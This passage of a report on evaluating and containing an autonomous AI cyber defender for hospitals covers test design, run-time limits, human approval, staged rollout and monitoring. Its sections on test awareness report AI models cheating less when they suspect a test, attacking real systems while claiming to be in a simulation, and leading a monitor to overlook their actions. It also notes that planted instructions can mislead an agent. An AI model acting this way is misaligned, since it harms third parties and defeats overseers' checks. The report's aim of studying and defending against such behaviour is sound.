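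They also recommend reporting the AI defender's contribution alongside the EDR's. Switching off the EDR's automatic actions would isolate the defender's effect, but the test network would then differ from most live ones, where those actions are on by default. The hospital group could run its four conditions with these actions on and off. It should also repeat the runs without the AI defender throughout the test period, not just at the start, to detect any changes in the EDR. The results from Horizon3.ai's laboratory come from one small network, one attack tool and one EDR, but the same problem can arise wherever two automated systems defend the same machines.

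### An exercise with people and a trial on real code

NATO's 2022 Cyber Coalition exercise in Estonia included a trial of an AI defender alongside people. *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise* (Blakely, Billings and colleagues, 2023) describes how six teams competed to achieve objectives and stop the others from achieving theirs. Each team's network depended on a simulated local power grid. The organisers gave a prototype agent to three randomly chosen teams and judged its contribution by how long systems stayed up and what the teams reported.

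Random assignment is a strength, because otherwise the best teams might have volunteered to use the agent. But six teams are too few to establish much. The most favourable result possible for the agent would be for all three teams with it to do better than all three without. There are 20 ways to choose three teams out of six, so there would be a 1 in 20 chance of that result even if the agent had no effect. The trial was more useful for finding improvements to the agent's automated responses and its interaction with operators.

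In 2026, a UK government trial used language models outside test networks. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how nine government organisations spent a month using leading models to search their public code for security flaws. The searches produced 407 findings for £13,000 in model usage, or about £32 each. Some of the flaws were critical and previously unknown, while others were already under control. The teams have since fixed all the critical flaws.

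The Centre warns that a high benchmark score does not guarantee that a model will find and fix real vulnerabilities. In its experience, the choice of model mattered less than how teams used it. The best results came from giving models narrow tasks within a structured process, with people checking anything important. The hospital group should therefore test its whole AI defender, including the tools and instructions, rather than rely on a supplier's score for the underlying model. The trial provides no direct evidence about containment, because the models searched code and took no defensive action on a live network. The number of flaws they missed is also unknown.

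### Models that suspect a test

Playbooks behave the same way in a test as in live use if they receive the same inputs, but an agent built on a recent language model may recognise that it is in a test and change its behaviour. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

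A test can still be useful when the model suspects it is being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, distinguishes a model's ability to recognise a test from *evaluation invariance*, the extent to which it behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Anthropic's audit found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of a test had affected something Mythos 5.2 did. cheema criticises the company for not reporting whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

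A small experiment suggests that a model can cheat much less when told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with or without a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work as very tentative, and these figures come from a single artificial task.

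Let s be the share of test runs in which a model suspects a test, r₁ its rate of bad behaviour when it does, and r₀ its rate when it does not. The test then measures

s × r₁ + (1 − s) × r₀.

With s at 96%, r₁ at 7% and r₀ at 34%, the test shows bad behaviour in about 8% of runs. If the model suspected nothing in live use, the true rate there would be 34%, about four times as high. The numbers come from different models and tasks, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why more test runs would not help, since they would only measure the 8% more precisely.

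The hospital group can estimate the effect by running the same scenarios with and without obvious signs of a test, and reporting the difference. It can also make the replica look like a network in daily use, with realistic device names, old files and routine messages between staff. Good results from the replica deserve less weight if the model behaves differently when the signs are present. Unchanged behaviour is encouraging, though the model may have suspected a test in both versions.

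### Models that mistake the real world for a test

Mistaking a real network for a simulated one is more dangerous than the reverse. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, including some of that summer's break-ins to real systems during security evaluations. The models were working on hacking exercises and had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

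In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

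In a separate incident at AISI, Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking test, affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access for the test.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, argue that developers should not excuse bad behaviour in a test on the grounds that the model believed nothing was real. In simulated versions of the AISI test, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If the hospital group's AI defender switches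 off monitoring in the replica because "this is only a lab", the group should record a failure.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed the problem. None of its security exercises had combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task with no permitted solution. The company later built such an exercise, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates do not predict live behaviour, because the exercise was designed to provoke harmful actions and models that concluded they were in a simulation were right. But a gap of about 50 points is good evidence that the newer models are less prone to this behaviour.

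The hospital group can include impossible tasks in its own tests. For example, an analyst might again ask for fewer laboratory alerts when the only way to reduce them is to switch off monitoring. The defender passes only if it reports that it cannot do the task within its permissions.

People or models that grade the results should review the actions before reading the model's explanations. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of them.

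The replica also needs to be safe. An AI defender that carries the hospitals' live EDR credentials into a test could isolate real ward machines while everyone believes it is practising. After its incident, UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered their design, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The hospital group should give the replica its own credentials and no route to the live network. Before each run, a tester can try to reach a harmless live address from inside the replica, and call off the run if the connection succeeds.

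## Setting limits on the AI defender while it runs

Even if the AI defender does well in the replica, it will sometimes attempt an isolation that would harm the hospitals. The group can prepare for this with *run-time limits*, rules that software outside the AI model enforces to block, delay, cap or reverse the model's actions. Some of these rules are simple enough to test completely, unlike the model.

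### Why a rule outside the model is easier to check

Suppose the group has 40 critical assets that the AI defender must never isolate on its own. It could write this rule into the agent's instructions. But planted text may override an instruction, and the agent may lose one during a long task, when it compresses its record of earlier steps to fit the model's input limit. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the NCSC raised this second problem in its August 2026 advice and told organisations not to rely on prompts alone.

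A small program between the AI defender and the EDR could enforce the limit instead. It compares the target of every request with the list of 40 assets and refuses any match, whatever alert led to the request. Testers can try all 320 combinations of the 40 assets and the eight actions in the group's inventory. Those results stay valid when the supplier changes the model, whereas the group has to repeat the back-test.

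The group still has to show that the list is right, that no request can reach the EDR by another route, and that the AI defender cannot alter the program. According to Turner, the NCSC warns that agents may find and exploit weaknesses in the controls around them. The program should therefore run on a separate machine, under an account that the AI defender cannot use.

### One request passes through the limits

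At 02:10, a technician installs an update on LAB-12, a laboratory workstation that sends blood results to the wards. The AI defender mistakes the update for an intrusion and sends the EDR a request to isolate the machine.

The AI defender's account is allowed only to isolate devices and disable personal accounts, so the request is within its permissions. Giving a system only the powers its task needs is called *least permission*. It prevents harm from powers that nobody meant the system to use. The May 2026 guidance on AI agents from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, gives an example. An agent that installs patches can write to any file, and when an insider asks it to install a patch and tidy up the firewall logs, it deletes the logs. The drawback of least permission is that when only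 a firewall change would stop an attack, the defender has to wait for a person to make it. The limit fails if software checks a permission once at start-up and relies on that result afterwards. The Five Eyes guidance therefore recommends checking every request and using credentials that expire when the job is done.

The list of protected critical assets stops the AI defender from isolating machines the hospitals cannot do without. LAB-12 is not on the list, because a second machine, LAB-11, can also send results. But the defender will not automatically isolate a listed machine even if an intruder reaches it. The list also fails when it is out of date or too narrow. For example, if it covers the login server but not the network switch in front of it, the defender can still isolate the switch, which has the same effect as isolating the server.

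Conditions that must stay true after any action can catch such cases. The group requires that staff at every hospital can log in and that at least one machine can send blood results. Before each action, a program uses a map of the network to work out what would remain connected. LAB-11 is running, so the request passes. If LAB-11 had been under repair, the program would have refused the request. The drawback is that the last working machine stays connected even if an intruder controls it. The check fails if the map is wrong. It also fails if requests to isolate both laboratory machines arrive in the same second and the program checks both before carrying out either, because both pass. The program therefore has to finish each request before checking the next.

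LAB-12 would be the third device isolated that hour, and the cap is 20. A cap limits the damage from a faulty update or from an intruder who provokes isolations. It would rarely block an isolation on ordinary days. If the usual 22 isolations a day came at random times, even a cap of five an hour would block any in only about three hours a year. In a ransomware outbreak that infects 60 laptops within an hour, however, a cap of 20 leaves 40 of them connected until an analyst lifts the cap. The count should cover the previous 60 minutes, because a count that restarts on the hour would allow 20 isolations at 01:59 and another 20 at 02:00.

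The EDR isolates LAB-12 at 02:11. The group applies its one-hour limit for ward machines to the laboratory too, so the isolation will end at 03:11 unless a named analyst extends it. With the cap, this prevents the AI defender from keeping more than 20 ward and laboratory machines offline at once without an analyst's agreement. The drawback, as on the wards, is that a real attack resumes if no analyst is free to extend the isolation. The time limit fails if the AI defender can isolate the machine again when the hour ends, so a repeat should also need an analyst's agreement. The timer should run on the isolated machine in case the AI defender's computer crashes.

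At 02:35 the technician phones the SOC, and at 02:40 an analyst reconnects LAB-12. This kind of rollback has to work remotely, which the repairs after McAfee's faulty update did not. The group should test it by isolating and reconnecting a spare machine of every type and checking that blood results flow again. Rollback does not recover work lost while a machine was isolated. It can also let a detected attack continue if an analyst reconnects a machine that really is infected.

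If the technician's update had been going out to every laboratory machine, the analyst could have used the stop control, which halts the AI defender. The NCSC says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug". Turner explains that this may mean cutting the agent's network access and its connection to the model as well as ending its process. If the AI defender were stopped for twelve hours, analysts would have to catch about one attack alert unaided. Even after a stop, commands already sent to the EDR may still take effect, and isolated devices stay isolated. Worse, if the AI defender has just cut off the login server, analysts may be unable to log in to stop it, so they need an emergency account that works without that server.

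None of these limits prevented the mistake, but LAB-12 was offline for only 29 minutes and the wards got their results from LAB-11.

### Handing control to a simpler system

The group could replace the whole AI defender when things start to go wrong, instead of filtering single requests. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s for control systems, works this way. Normally, the system is run by a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify. A simple controller, which engineers can verify, is kept ready as a backup. A decision module monitors the state of the system and switches to the simple controller before the complex one does serious harm. Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, whose flight computers had a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

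The decision module has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. At the hospitals, the simple controller could be a fixed playbook that isolates an office laptop when the EDR confirms ransomware and calls an analyst about everything else. Suppose the hospitals can cope with 60 devices offline, and the AI defender could isolate 15 more before a switch takes effect. The decision module then has to switch when 45 are offline.

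Engineers can use an aircraft's equations of motion to calculate the states from which the simple controller can recover. No such equations describe an intruder, so nobody can prove that the playbook would regain control of a hospital network. An intruder might even provoke the switch in order to face the weaker defender. Simplex can therefore limit the harm the AI defender does by acting, but it cannot guarantee similar protection against the attack itself.

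### Agent-Lock

Addington's *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, presented in February 2026 at a workshop of the NDSS security conference, describes a prototype called Agent-Lock that combines several of these limits. Agent-Lock sits between a language-model agent and the tools that carry out its actions. It treats the agent's proposed actions as untrusted and checks them against records of the organisation's devices, accounts, maintenance windows, approved changes and network connections. It also gives each device a tier, and Tier 0 contains the most critical devices, such as login servers.

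The checks have three stages:

1. Before the agent reads a log entry, Agent-Lock removes or neutralises text that looks like an instruction, and labels each field with its source.
2. The agent has to submit its plan in a fixed format that names the action, the target, the evidence and a way to undo the action. A program written as explicit rules then allows the plan, blocks it or passes it to a person. It blocks high-impact actions that rest on evidence from sources with low trust scores.
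3. Further rules apply to sequences of actions. They cap disruptive actions over a period and refuse any sequence that would cut off monitoring or login services. More than three medium-risk actions within 60 seconds go to a person.

Agent-Lock updates its trust in a source after each incident:

new trust = (1 − η) × old trust + η × outcome

The outcome is 1 if the evidence proved good and 0 if it proved bad, and η sets how fast trust changes. With η at 0.1, one bad outcome lowers a trust score from 0.90 to 0.81. Four good outcomes raise a score from 0.70 to 0.80, so a patient intruder could build up trust with accurate evidence before planting something false.

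Addington proves that if an attacker has manipulated at most one log record in a step, no action executed in that step can disrupt a Tier 0 asset. A fixed rule blocks every disruptive action that targets Tier 0, whatever the logs contain, so a manipulated record can change only what the agent proposes. The proof assumes that the tiers are correct, that the tools behave exactly as expected in Agent-Lock's design, and that the attacker cannot change the device records or Agent-Lock's code.

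The rule never reads the logs, so it would hold even if the attacker had altered a thousand records. The limit of one manipulated record therefore matters far less than the other assumptions. Agent-Lock copies the device records once an hour and may keep the copy for another hour, so a server that has just become critical could have the wrong tier for up to two hours. The proof also depends on which actions count as disruptive. Addington gives isolation, shutdown, revoking a user and changing access rules as examples, but not killing a process, although killing the login program would also stop logins. The proof does not cover ward workstations or other devices outside Tier 0. It also gives no assurance about missed attacks, because a system that refused every request would meet the same condition.

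Addington made 50 artificial incidents from a public dataset of botnet traffic and ran each five times. Twenty were genuine threats, 15 were unusual but harmless events, 10 contained planted instructions, and 5 were faked logs that blamed the organisation's own machines. The agent used GPT-4, a model from 2023.

| Result | No guardrail | Format check only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action on genuine threats | 98% | 96% | 94% |
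| Wrong or harmful action on harmless events | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Wrong or harmful action on planted instructions and faked logs | 22% | 18% | 0% |

The checks added an average of 54 milliseconds, compared with the two to five seconds GPT-4 took to answer. They blocked 6% of valid actions. At the same rate, they would block about 43 correct responses to attack alerts a year at the hospital group, while the AI defender itself misses about seven.

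These results cover only the second stage, so the log cleaning and the sequence rules remain untested, including the rule that keeps login services reachable. The zeros are also less precise than they look, because five runs of one incident are not independent tests, and no failures in 15 incidents is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 18%. When Addington switched off the check on sources, 8 of the 10 planted instructions succeeded. That is more than half of the 15 incidents in the table's last row, which is hard to reconcile with the agent with no guardrail going wrong in only 22% of runs. The proof firmly supports a claim about one narrow danger, and the experiment is early evidence that the wider design may work.

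### Human approval as a limit

A person who has to approve an action is one more run-time limit, and also has a cost and ways of failing. Turner sets out the three arrangements that the NCSC distinguishes. The hospital group might use them like this:

| Arrangement | What people do | Possible use at the hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approve each action before it happens | Isolating a critical asset |
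| Human on the loop | Watch and step in if necessary | Isolating a ward, laboratory or office machine |
| Human out of the loop | No review | Blocking an office laptop's new outside connections for ten minutes |

The Five Eyes guidance uses "human in the loop" more broadly, to cover supervision and review as well as approval. It calls for prior approval of high-impact actions and says that designers or operators, never the agent, must decide which actions need approval. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks. Taken strictly, that advice would rule out letting an agent isolate servers at all. The Australian Signals Directorate's separate guidance on AI in cyber defence is easier to apply because it accepts autonomous actions that are narrow, approved in advance and reversible. Isolating an office laptop can meet all three conditions.

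Approval helps only if the reviewer notices mistakes. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some students had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, these students responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended something wrong, they followed it about 65% of the time, although reliable instruments contradicted it. If analysts deferred to the AI defender as often, they would approve about 13 of its 20 mistaken isolations a day.

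Security analysts may behave differently from students in a simulator, and those who see mostly false alarms may err in the other direction by refusing correct proposals. If they refused one in ten, they would refuse correct proposals on about 72 attack alerts a year, ten times as many as the AI defender misses. Fatigue could make either habit worse. The Australian Signals Directorate lists both over-reliance on AI and "oversight fatigue" among the risks, and suggests asking suppliers how they prevent over-reliance.

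The hospital group can test its reviewers by mixing proposals with known answers into their normal work, without letting the planted ones take effect. If analysts wrongly approve 5 of 50 bad proposals, their true error rate on such proposals is probably between 3% and 22%. The group also needs a similar test with genuine attacks, because a reviewer who refuses everything would pass the first one. The term *human in the loop* does not always mean that someone checks each action. *Human in the Loop (HITL)*, from the UK's Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), describes it as people remaining ultimately accountable for an AI system's actions. An analyst who approves every request without reading it is still accountable but does not limit what the system does.

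Approval also takes time. A SOC can keep up with 22 proposals a day, but alerts from attacks do not arrive evenly. If ten proposals arrive at once and the only analyst on shift needs 15 minutes to review each, the last decision comes after two and a half hours. If ransomware doubled the number of infected machines every two minutes, an infection on one laptop would spread to about 180 machines during a single 15-minute review.

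A human on the loop avoids this delay, but an isolation takes effect in seconds, so in practice the analyst can only reverse it. This arrangement therefore depends on how well the group's expiry and rollback work. It is also weakest at night. Turner reports that the NCSC suggests running autonomous agents in office hours at first, when more people can watch them.

### Whether safe limits leave any benefit

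One objection is that limits tight enough to make the AI defender safe also make it useless, because speed was the main reason for buying it. According to Computer Weekly, the NCSC envisages that the agents in its Cyber Shield will not necessarily need human intervention.

Analyst review slows the response only for critical assets, where a mistaken isolation could stop a hospital from operating. Suppose that 18 of the 22 isolations proposed on an average day concern ordinary machines and 4 concern critical assets. The AI defender can act on the 18 at once, and reviewing the other 4 takes an analyst an hour. If attacks were spread over devices in the same proportion, about 82% would still get an immediate response.

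An attacker who knows about the limits will not keep to that proportion. Someone who reaches a protected server can work from there, knowing that the AI defender will not isolate it. Agent-Lock's cautious default makes this easier by treating any device missing from its records as Tier 0. An intruder's own laptop, plugged into a hospital network socket, would get the same protection as the login server. The hospital group should instead treat unknown devices as unprotected unless they carry traffic for a critical service.

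The group can make protected servers less useful to intruders by allowing the AI defender to take smaller actions on them. It could disable the stolen account, or block the server's connections to addresses it has never contacted before, while logins continue. Adding a second login server helps even more. The group can then let the AI defender isolate an infected login server immediately, as long as the other stays reachable. An intruder who controls both still keeps one until an analyst decides what to do.

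The group also has to decide what happens if the analyst does not answer. If the AI defender may isolate the last login server after ten minutes of silence, an intruder can trigger the isolation by flooding the SOC with alerts so that the analyst does not respond in time. If the defender has to wait for approval, the intruder keeps the server for as long as the flood lasts. Waiting is the better default here, because isolating the server is certain to cut off every login, but this default requires a second person on call.

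Fixed protections that need no decision during an attack can make waiting for an analyst less dangerous. MalwareTech notes that WannaCry used a flaw in SMB, the most common network file-sharing protocol. A permanent rule that stops office laptops from sharing files directly with each other would slow a similar worm without an AI defender or an approval. The rule would not protect the servers that laptops must reach, so for those the group still has to choose between risking a mistaken isolation and waiting for an analyst to answer.

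## Moving from shadow running to live action, and watching afterwards

The run-time limits cap the harm the AI defender can do on the live network, but they do not show that it is ready to work there. The hospital group can find that out by extending its authority in five stages, with an entry test for each:

1. In *shadow running*, the AI defender judges live alerts, and a program records the actions it chooses without carrying them out.
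2. The AI defender suggests actions to analysts, who investigate and act themselves.
3. It acts once an analyst has approved.
4. It isolates office laptops unsupervised, at first in one department.
5. It also isolates ward and laboratory machines unsupervised. Critical assets still need approval.

The NCSC's general advice is to "start small" and plan for failure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. In the CSET report *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) called for thresholds that match an agent's proven capability to the risk of the decisions it may make. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026) propose such a scheme in *SecODD*. An agent's authority would be advisory, reversible, high-impact or halted, and it would need evidence from shadow running and red-team tests before taking high-impact actions. They tested the scheme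 on two invented incidents, not in a working SOC.

Some developers move a system from shadow running to live action when its users feel ready. In *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025), an assistant called CyberAlly gained autonomy as analysts came to trust it. Trust is a poor basis for this decision, because it can grow during months when the system faces no attacks.

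### What shadow running can measure

The shadow log shows how often the AI defender would have acted, on which devices and how soon after each alert. The alerts are new, so the system cannot have trained on them. If the log contains four requests a week to isolate the login server, staff can look for the cause before a live isolation stops anyone from logging in.

But as in the back-test, attacks carry on whatever the AI defender chooses, so the log may show more isolations than the defender would make in live action. The log also does not show what a ward would have lost if the device had been isolated. Staff can find out some of this by phoning the device's user and asking what they were doing at the time.

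It is harder to find out how long a mistake would last. Mechdyne, an IT services company, describes a case in which a legitimate file triggered a quarantine of clients' machines. Its staff kept the machines offline until the supplier confirmed that nobody had tampered with the file. A shadow log would have recorded the decision to quarantine the machines, but not how long they would stay offline.

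Shadow running would not reveal attacks that provoke the defender into harmful actions, because attackers have no reason to provoke a defender that never acts. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports a warning from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, that in certain conditions an attacker could use the new feature to disable all user accounts. The red team has to look for such attacks in the replica.

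### Microsoft's 30-day audit

Microsoft recommends a kind of shadow running for its attack surface reduction rules, which block behaviour common in attacks, such as reading passwords from a computer's memory. In audit mode, a rule blocks nothing but gives customers "a record of what would have happened". Microsoft says about 30 days of this gives a good baseline and shows which business programs need an exemption.

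Administrators then turn on blocking for a first group of devices, or "ring", starting with the rule that triggered least often. They audit again in each further ring before they block, and Microsoft tells them to switch off any rule that causes problems or return it to audit mode. The American cyber security agency CISA sets out the same sequence.

The sequence suits an AI defender well, but the 30-day period is less suitable. A month is long enough to catch most of the ordinary work that a rule would interrupt, including payroll and monthly updates, but far too short to show how a system handles attacks. The Illinois supercomputing centre had 11 successful attacks in four years. At that rate, a 30-day trial has an 80% chance of containing none, in which case a system that detects nothing would pass. The hospital group should therefore run each stage for at least a month, to cover the monthly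 routine, and also require a minimum number of cases.

### How many cases each stage needs

The cases cannot all be free of mistaken isolations, because about 20 of the AI defender's 22 proposals a day are mistaken. The group has to decide which errors would rule out the next stage and how often it could accept them. The rule of three then gives the number of cases without such an error that it needs for 95% confidence. Suppose that 10 of the 22 proposals concern office laptops, 8 concern ward, laboratory and other ordinary machines, and 4 concern critical assets:

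| Stage to enter | Error that counts | Highest acceptable rate | Cases without an error | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | Missing a planted attack | 1 in 10 | 30 planted attacks | 2 weeks |
| Action after approval | Missing a planted attack | 1 in 20 | 60 planted attacks | 4 weeks |
| Unsupervised action on laptops | Proposing an isolation that would stop urgent work | 1 in 500 | 1,500 laptop proposals | 5 months |
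| Wider action | The same error on other ordinary machines | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 proposals | 1 year |

Before shadow running starts, testers also have to confirm that none of the AI defender's requests can reach the EDR.

A planted attack is a harmless imitation that testers run on the live network without telling the analysts on shift. Waiting for 60 real attacks at the Illinois rate would take about 22 years. Prinos and Brush ran 20 attacks in nine days in their laboratory, and the times in the table assume that the hospitals can match that rate. The attacks have to use different techniques to count as separate cases.

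Checking a sample of the alerts that the AI defender leaves alone cannot replace planted attacks. It leaves about 7.3 million alone each year, and by the back-test's estimate only seven of those belong to attacks, so a sample would probably miss them. The group should exclude planted attacks when it calculates precision, because two extra attack alerts a day would raise the measured figure from 9% to about 17%.

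Developers must also report every attempt at an entry test. A system that misses one attack in ten has a 4% chance of catching all 30 planted attacks. If its developers can run the test ten times and report only the best result, the chance that they can report a perfect score is 35%.

Tests that check only whether a system finds the attack would let through systems that act too readily. *OpenSec* (2026) tested four leading models on 40 simulated incidents each. Every model identified the real threat when it acted, but the models contained other targets too readily. *OpenSec* also measures how often a model fetches trusted evidence about a target before containing it, a measure the hospital group could add to its entry tests.

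The approval stage can make the AI defender look safer than it is, because analysts reject many of its mistaken proposals before they do harm. The group should therefore count rejected proposals too, and ask users whether the proposed isolations would have stopped urgent work.

The last row of the table is a more serious problem, because no version will last the year it requires if the group retrains the AI defender every quarter. The group could accept a rate of 1 in 100 for ward and laboratory machines, which would take 300 proposals, or about 38 days, to show. It would then rely on the one-hour time limit to contain the harm from each mistake. It could also run the most dangerous situations in the replica. If neither option is acceptable, actions on these machines should continue to need approval.

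### Comparing the AI defender with analysts

Passing these tests does not show that the AI defender does better than the analysts it would replace. A direct comparison could also mislead. If the AI defender worked nights and analysts worked days, any difference in results might be due to the time of day. To avoid this, software could decide at random, for each incident on an office laptop, whether the AI defender responds at once or an analyst responds without seeing its verdict. All alerts from one incident must be assigned together, because containment by either the AI defender or the analyst would affect the other's results.

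An attack can still spread from a laptop on one side of the comparison to a laptop on the other. The group could instead assign whole departments to one arrangement or the other and swap them each week. In either design, it would compare the two arrangements on the share of attacks contained in time and the hours of work lost. The lost hours would also give a direct estimate of H, the harm of a mistaken isolation, which the back-test could not.

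If analysts contain 80% of attacks in time and the AI defender contains 95%, the trial needs about 75 attacks for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Collecting that many would take 55 years with real attacks at the Illinois rate, or about ten weeks with planted ones.

The share of attacks contained matters as much as the speed of containment. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulated the response to 73 attack cases over two days. When people reviewed every alert, they contained 32 cases, with a median time of 28.7 minutes. Automatic containment had a median time of 8.9 minutes but contained only 17 cases, partly because the model closed alerts from real attacks as harmless. It took 16 actions a day, of which 2 were wrongful. The human delays came from an assumed distribution, so the exact figures mean little for a real SOC. Still, the results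 suggest that a model allowed to isolate laptops should not automatically be allowed to close alerts.

The best trial with real analysts tested phishing triage, not containment. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, randomly divided 167 security analysts into three groups. Each analyst judged 25 emails that staff had reported as suspicious. The first group worked without AI, the second saw the emails in an order chosen by Microsoft's agent, and the third also saw the agent's verdicts and explanations. Bono planted errors among the verdicts.

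Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute if they skipped those classified as harmless. Skipping accounted for 83% of that gain. But when the agent wrongly classified a malicious email as harmless, analysts who saw the verdict missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts without AI. Bono concludes that showing analysts the emails that the agent has cleared has little benefit. A hospital could equally conclude that analysts should check a sample of those emails without seeing the verdicts, since unaided analysts caught most of the malicious emails that the agent missed.

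Other comparisons are weaker. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared 89 organisations that had adopted Microsoft's Security Copilot with 88 similar ones that had not. Adopters resolved incidents 30% faster by the third month, with no clear difference in the first two. Bono et al. acknowledge that they cannot rule out other explanations, such as that adopters may have hired more analysts at the same time. *SIR-Bench* (2026) reports that an agent recognised 97.1% of real attacks, compared with 85–90% for analysts, but the analysts' figures come from general operational data, not the same cases.

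No one appears to have published a randomised trial of automatic containment in live networks, or an independent figure for how often it is mistaken. The 99% precision figure comes from Microsoft itself. Microsoft's account of the attack on QNET shows that its product can isolate a device within 128 seconds of the first detection, but a single success chosen by the supplier gives no error rate. Security Point Break (2026), a security blog, reports that another Microsoft agent, which detects threats but does not contain them, had 81% precision across 150 organisations. The blog adds that virtually no competitors have published comparable data. The hospital group therefore has to measure its own rate of mistaken containment, and could help others by publishing it.

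### What to watch in service

Once the AI defender acts unsupervised, staff need a record they can use to reconstruct every decision. Kang and colleagues would log the alert, the model and policy versions, the confidence score, the actions considered, the commands sent and any human override, and keep the log in storage that the agent cannot rewrite. The hospital group should also record when and why staff reconnected each device, and any related calls to the IT service desk. It can test the log by picking ten old isolations and asking someone who was not on shift to explain them from the log.

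One early sign of a serious problem is a change in the number of isolations that staff reverse. Of the 10 laptop isolations on an average day, about 9 are mistaken. If mistakes occurred at random, there would be 20 or more in one day only about once in two and a half years, so such a day calls for an investigation. A sudden drop in reversals also needs checking, because analysts may have stopped looking for mistakes.

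Near misses are another warning. If a limit usually blocks one request a month to isolate the login server and then blocks five in a week, something has changed, even though no one has been locked out. The group should also track how long healthy devices stay offline.

The group has to decide in advance what will make it withdraw authority. After an incident, the people who bought the system will have reasons to call it a one-off. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) gives its simulated defenders a budget of 10 false-positive responses per run, and calls for a tolerance fixed in advance and a way to escalate when the budget runs out. Kang and colleagues would suspend an agent's authority if a rollback rehearsal fails or takes too long. The hospital group's rules might be:

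| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| An isolation of a critical asset takes effect without approval | Halt the AI defender until staff find the cause |
| Staff reverse 20 or more laptop isolations in a day | Require approval for every isolation |
| A test rollback fails or takes more than 15 minutes | Require approval until a repeat test succeeds |
| The AI defender misses 2 or more of the month's 10 planted attacks | Return to the last version that passed |
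| The calendar of planned maintenance is missing or out of date | Suggestions only |

The last rule comes from one of Kang and colleagues' scenarios, in which an agent mistakes an approved file transfer for ransomware because it has no information about the transfer.

Stopping rules can give false alarms. If the AI defender misses 5% of attacks, the highest rate the group accepts, the rule on planted attacks will trigger about once a year by chance. If its miss rate rises to 20%, the rule has an 86% chance of triggering within two months. A stricter rule would detect that rise sooner but would more often interrupt a defender that is performing acceptably. Someone also has to apply the rules. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that the NCSC recommends naming the people responsible for an agent in higher-risk uses.

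### Changes that end the approval

The approval covers the combination of model, tools, limits and network that the group tested, so it lapses when the model version changes. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) proposes that every update must pass a minimum-recall test before deployment. A model that flagged every alert would pass this test, so the hospital group also needs a maximum false-positive rate. The new version can then run in shadow beside the old one.

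When the AI defender gets a new tool or permission, it goes back to shadow running for the actions this makes possible. It can keep its existing authority over laptops if the change does not affect that authority. When the group takes over another hospital, the AI defender starts in shadow there. Oesch and colleagues point out that even an agent proven in one real network may not be easy to retrain for another with different data, layout or goals. After an EDR update, the group repeats the tests of limits and rollback and plants a few attacks, because the same request may now have a different effect.

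Suppliers do not always announce such changes. If the AI defender relies on a language model that runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can replace the model overnight under the same name. Microsoft says it maintains its attack disruption models in a continuous cycle with no single release point. Its cloud service also maintains the criteria for one of its attack surface reduction rules, and customers cannot set them. The sudden jump in containment events that Prinos and Brush saw included new types of containment. Leftover alerts may explain part of the jump, but outsiders could not tell how much.

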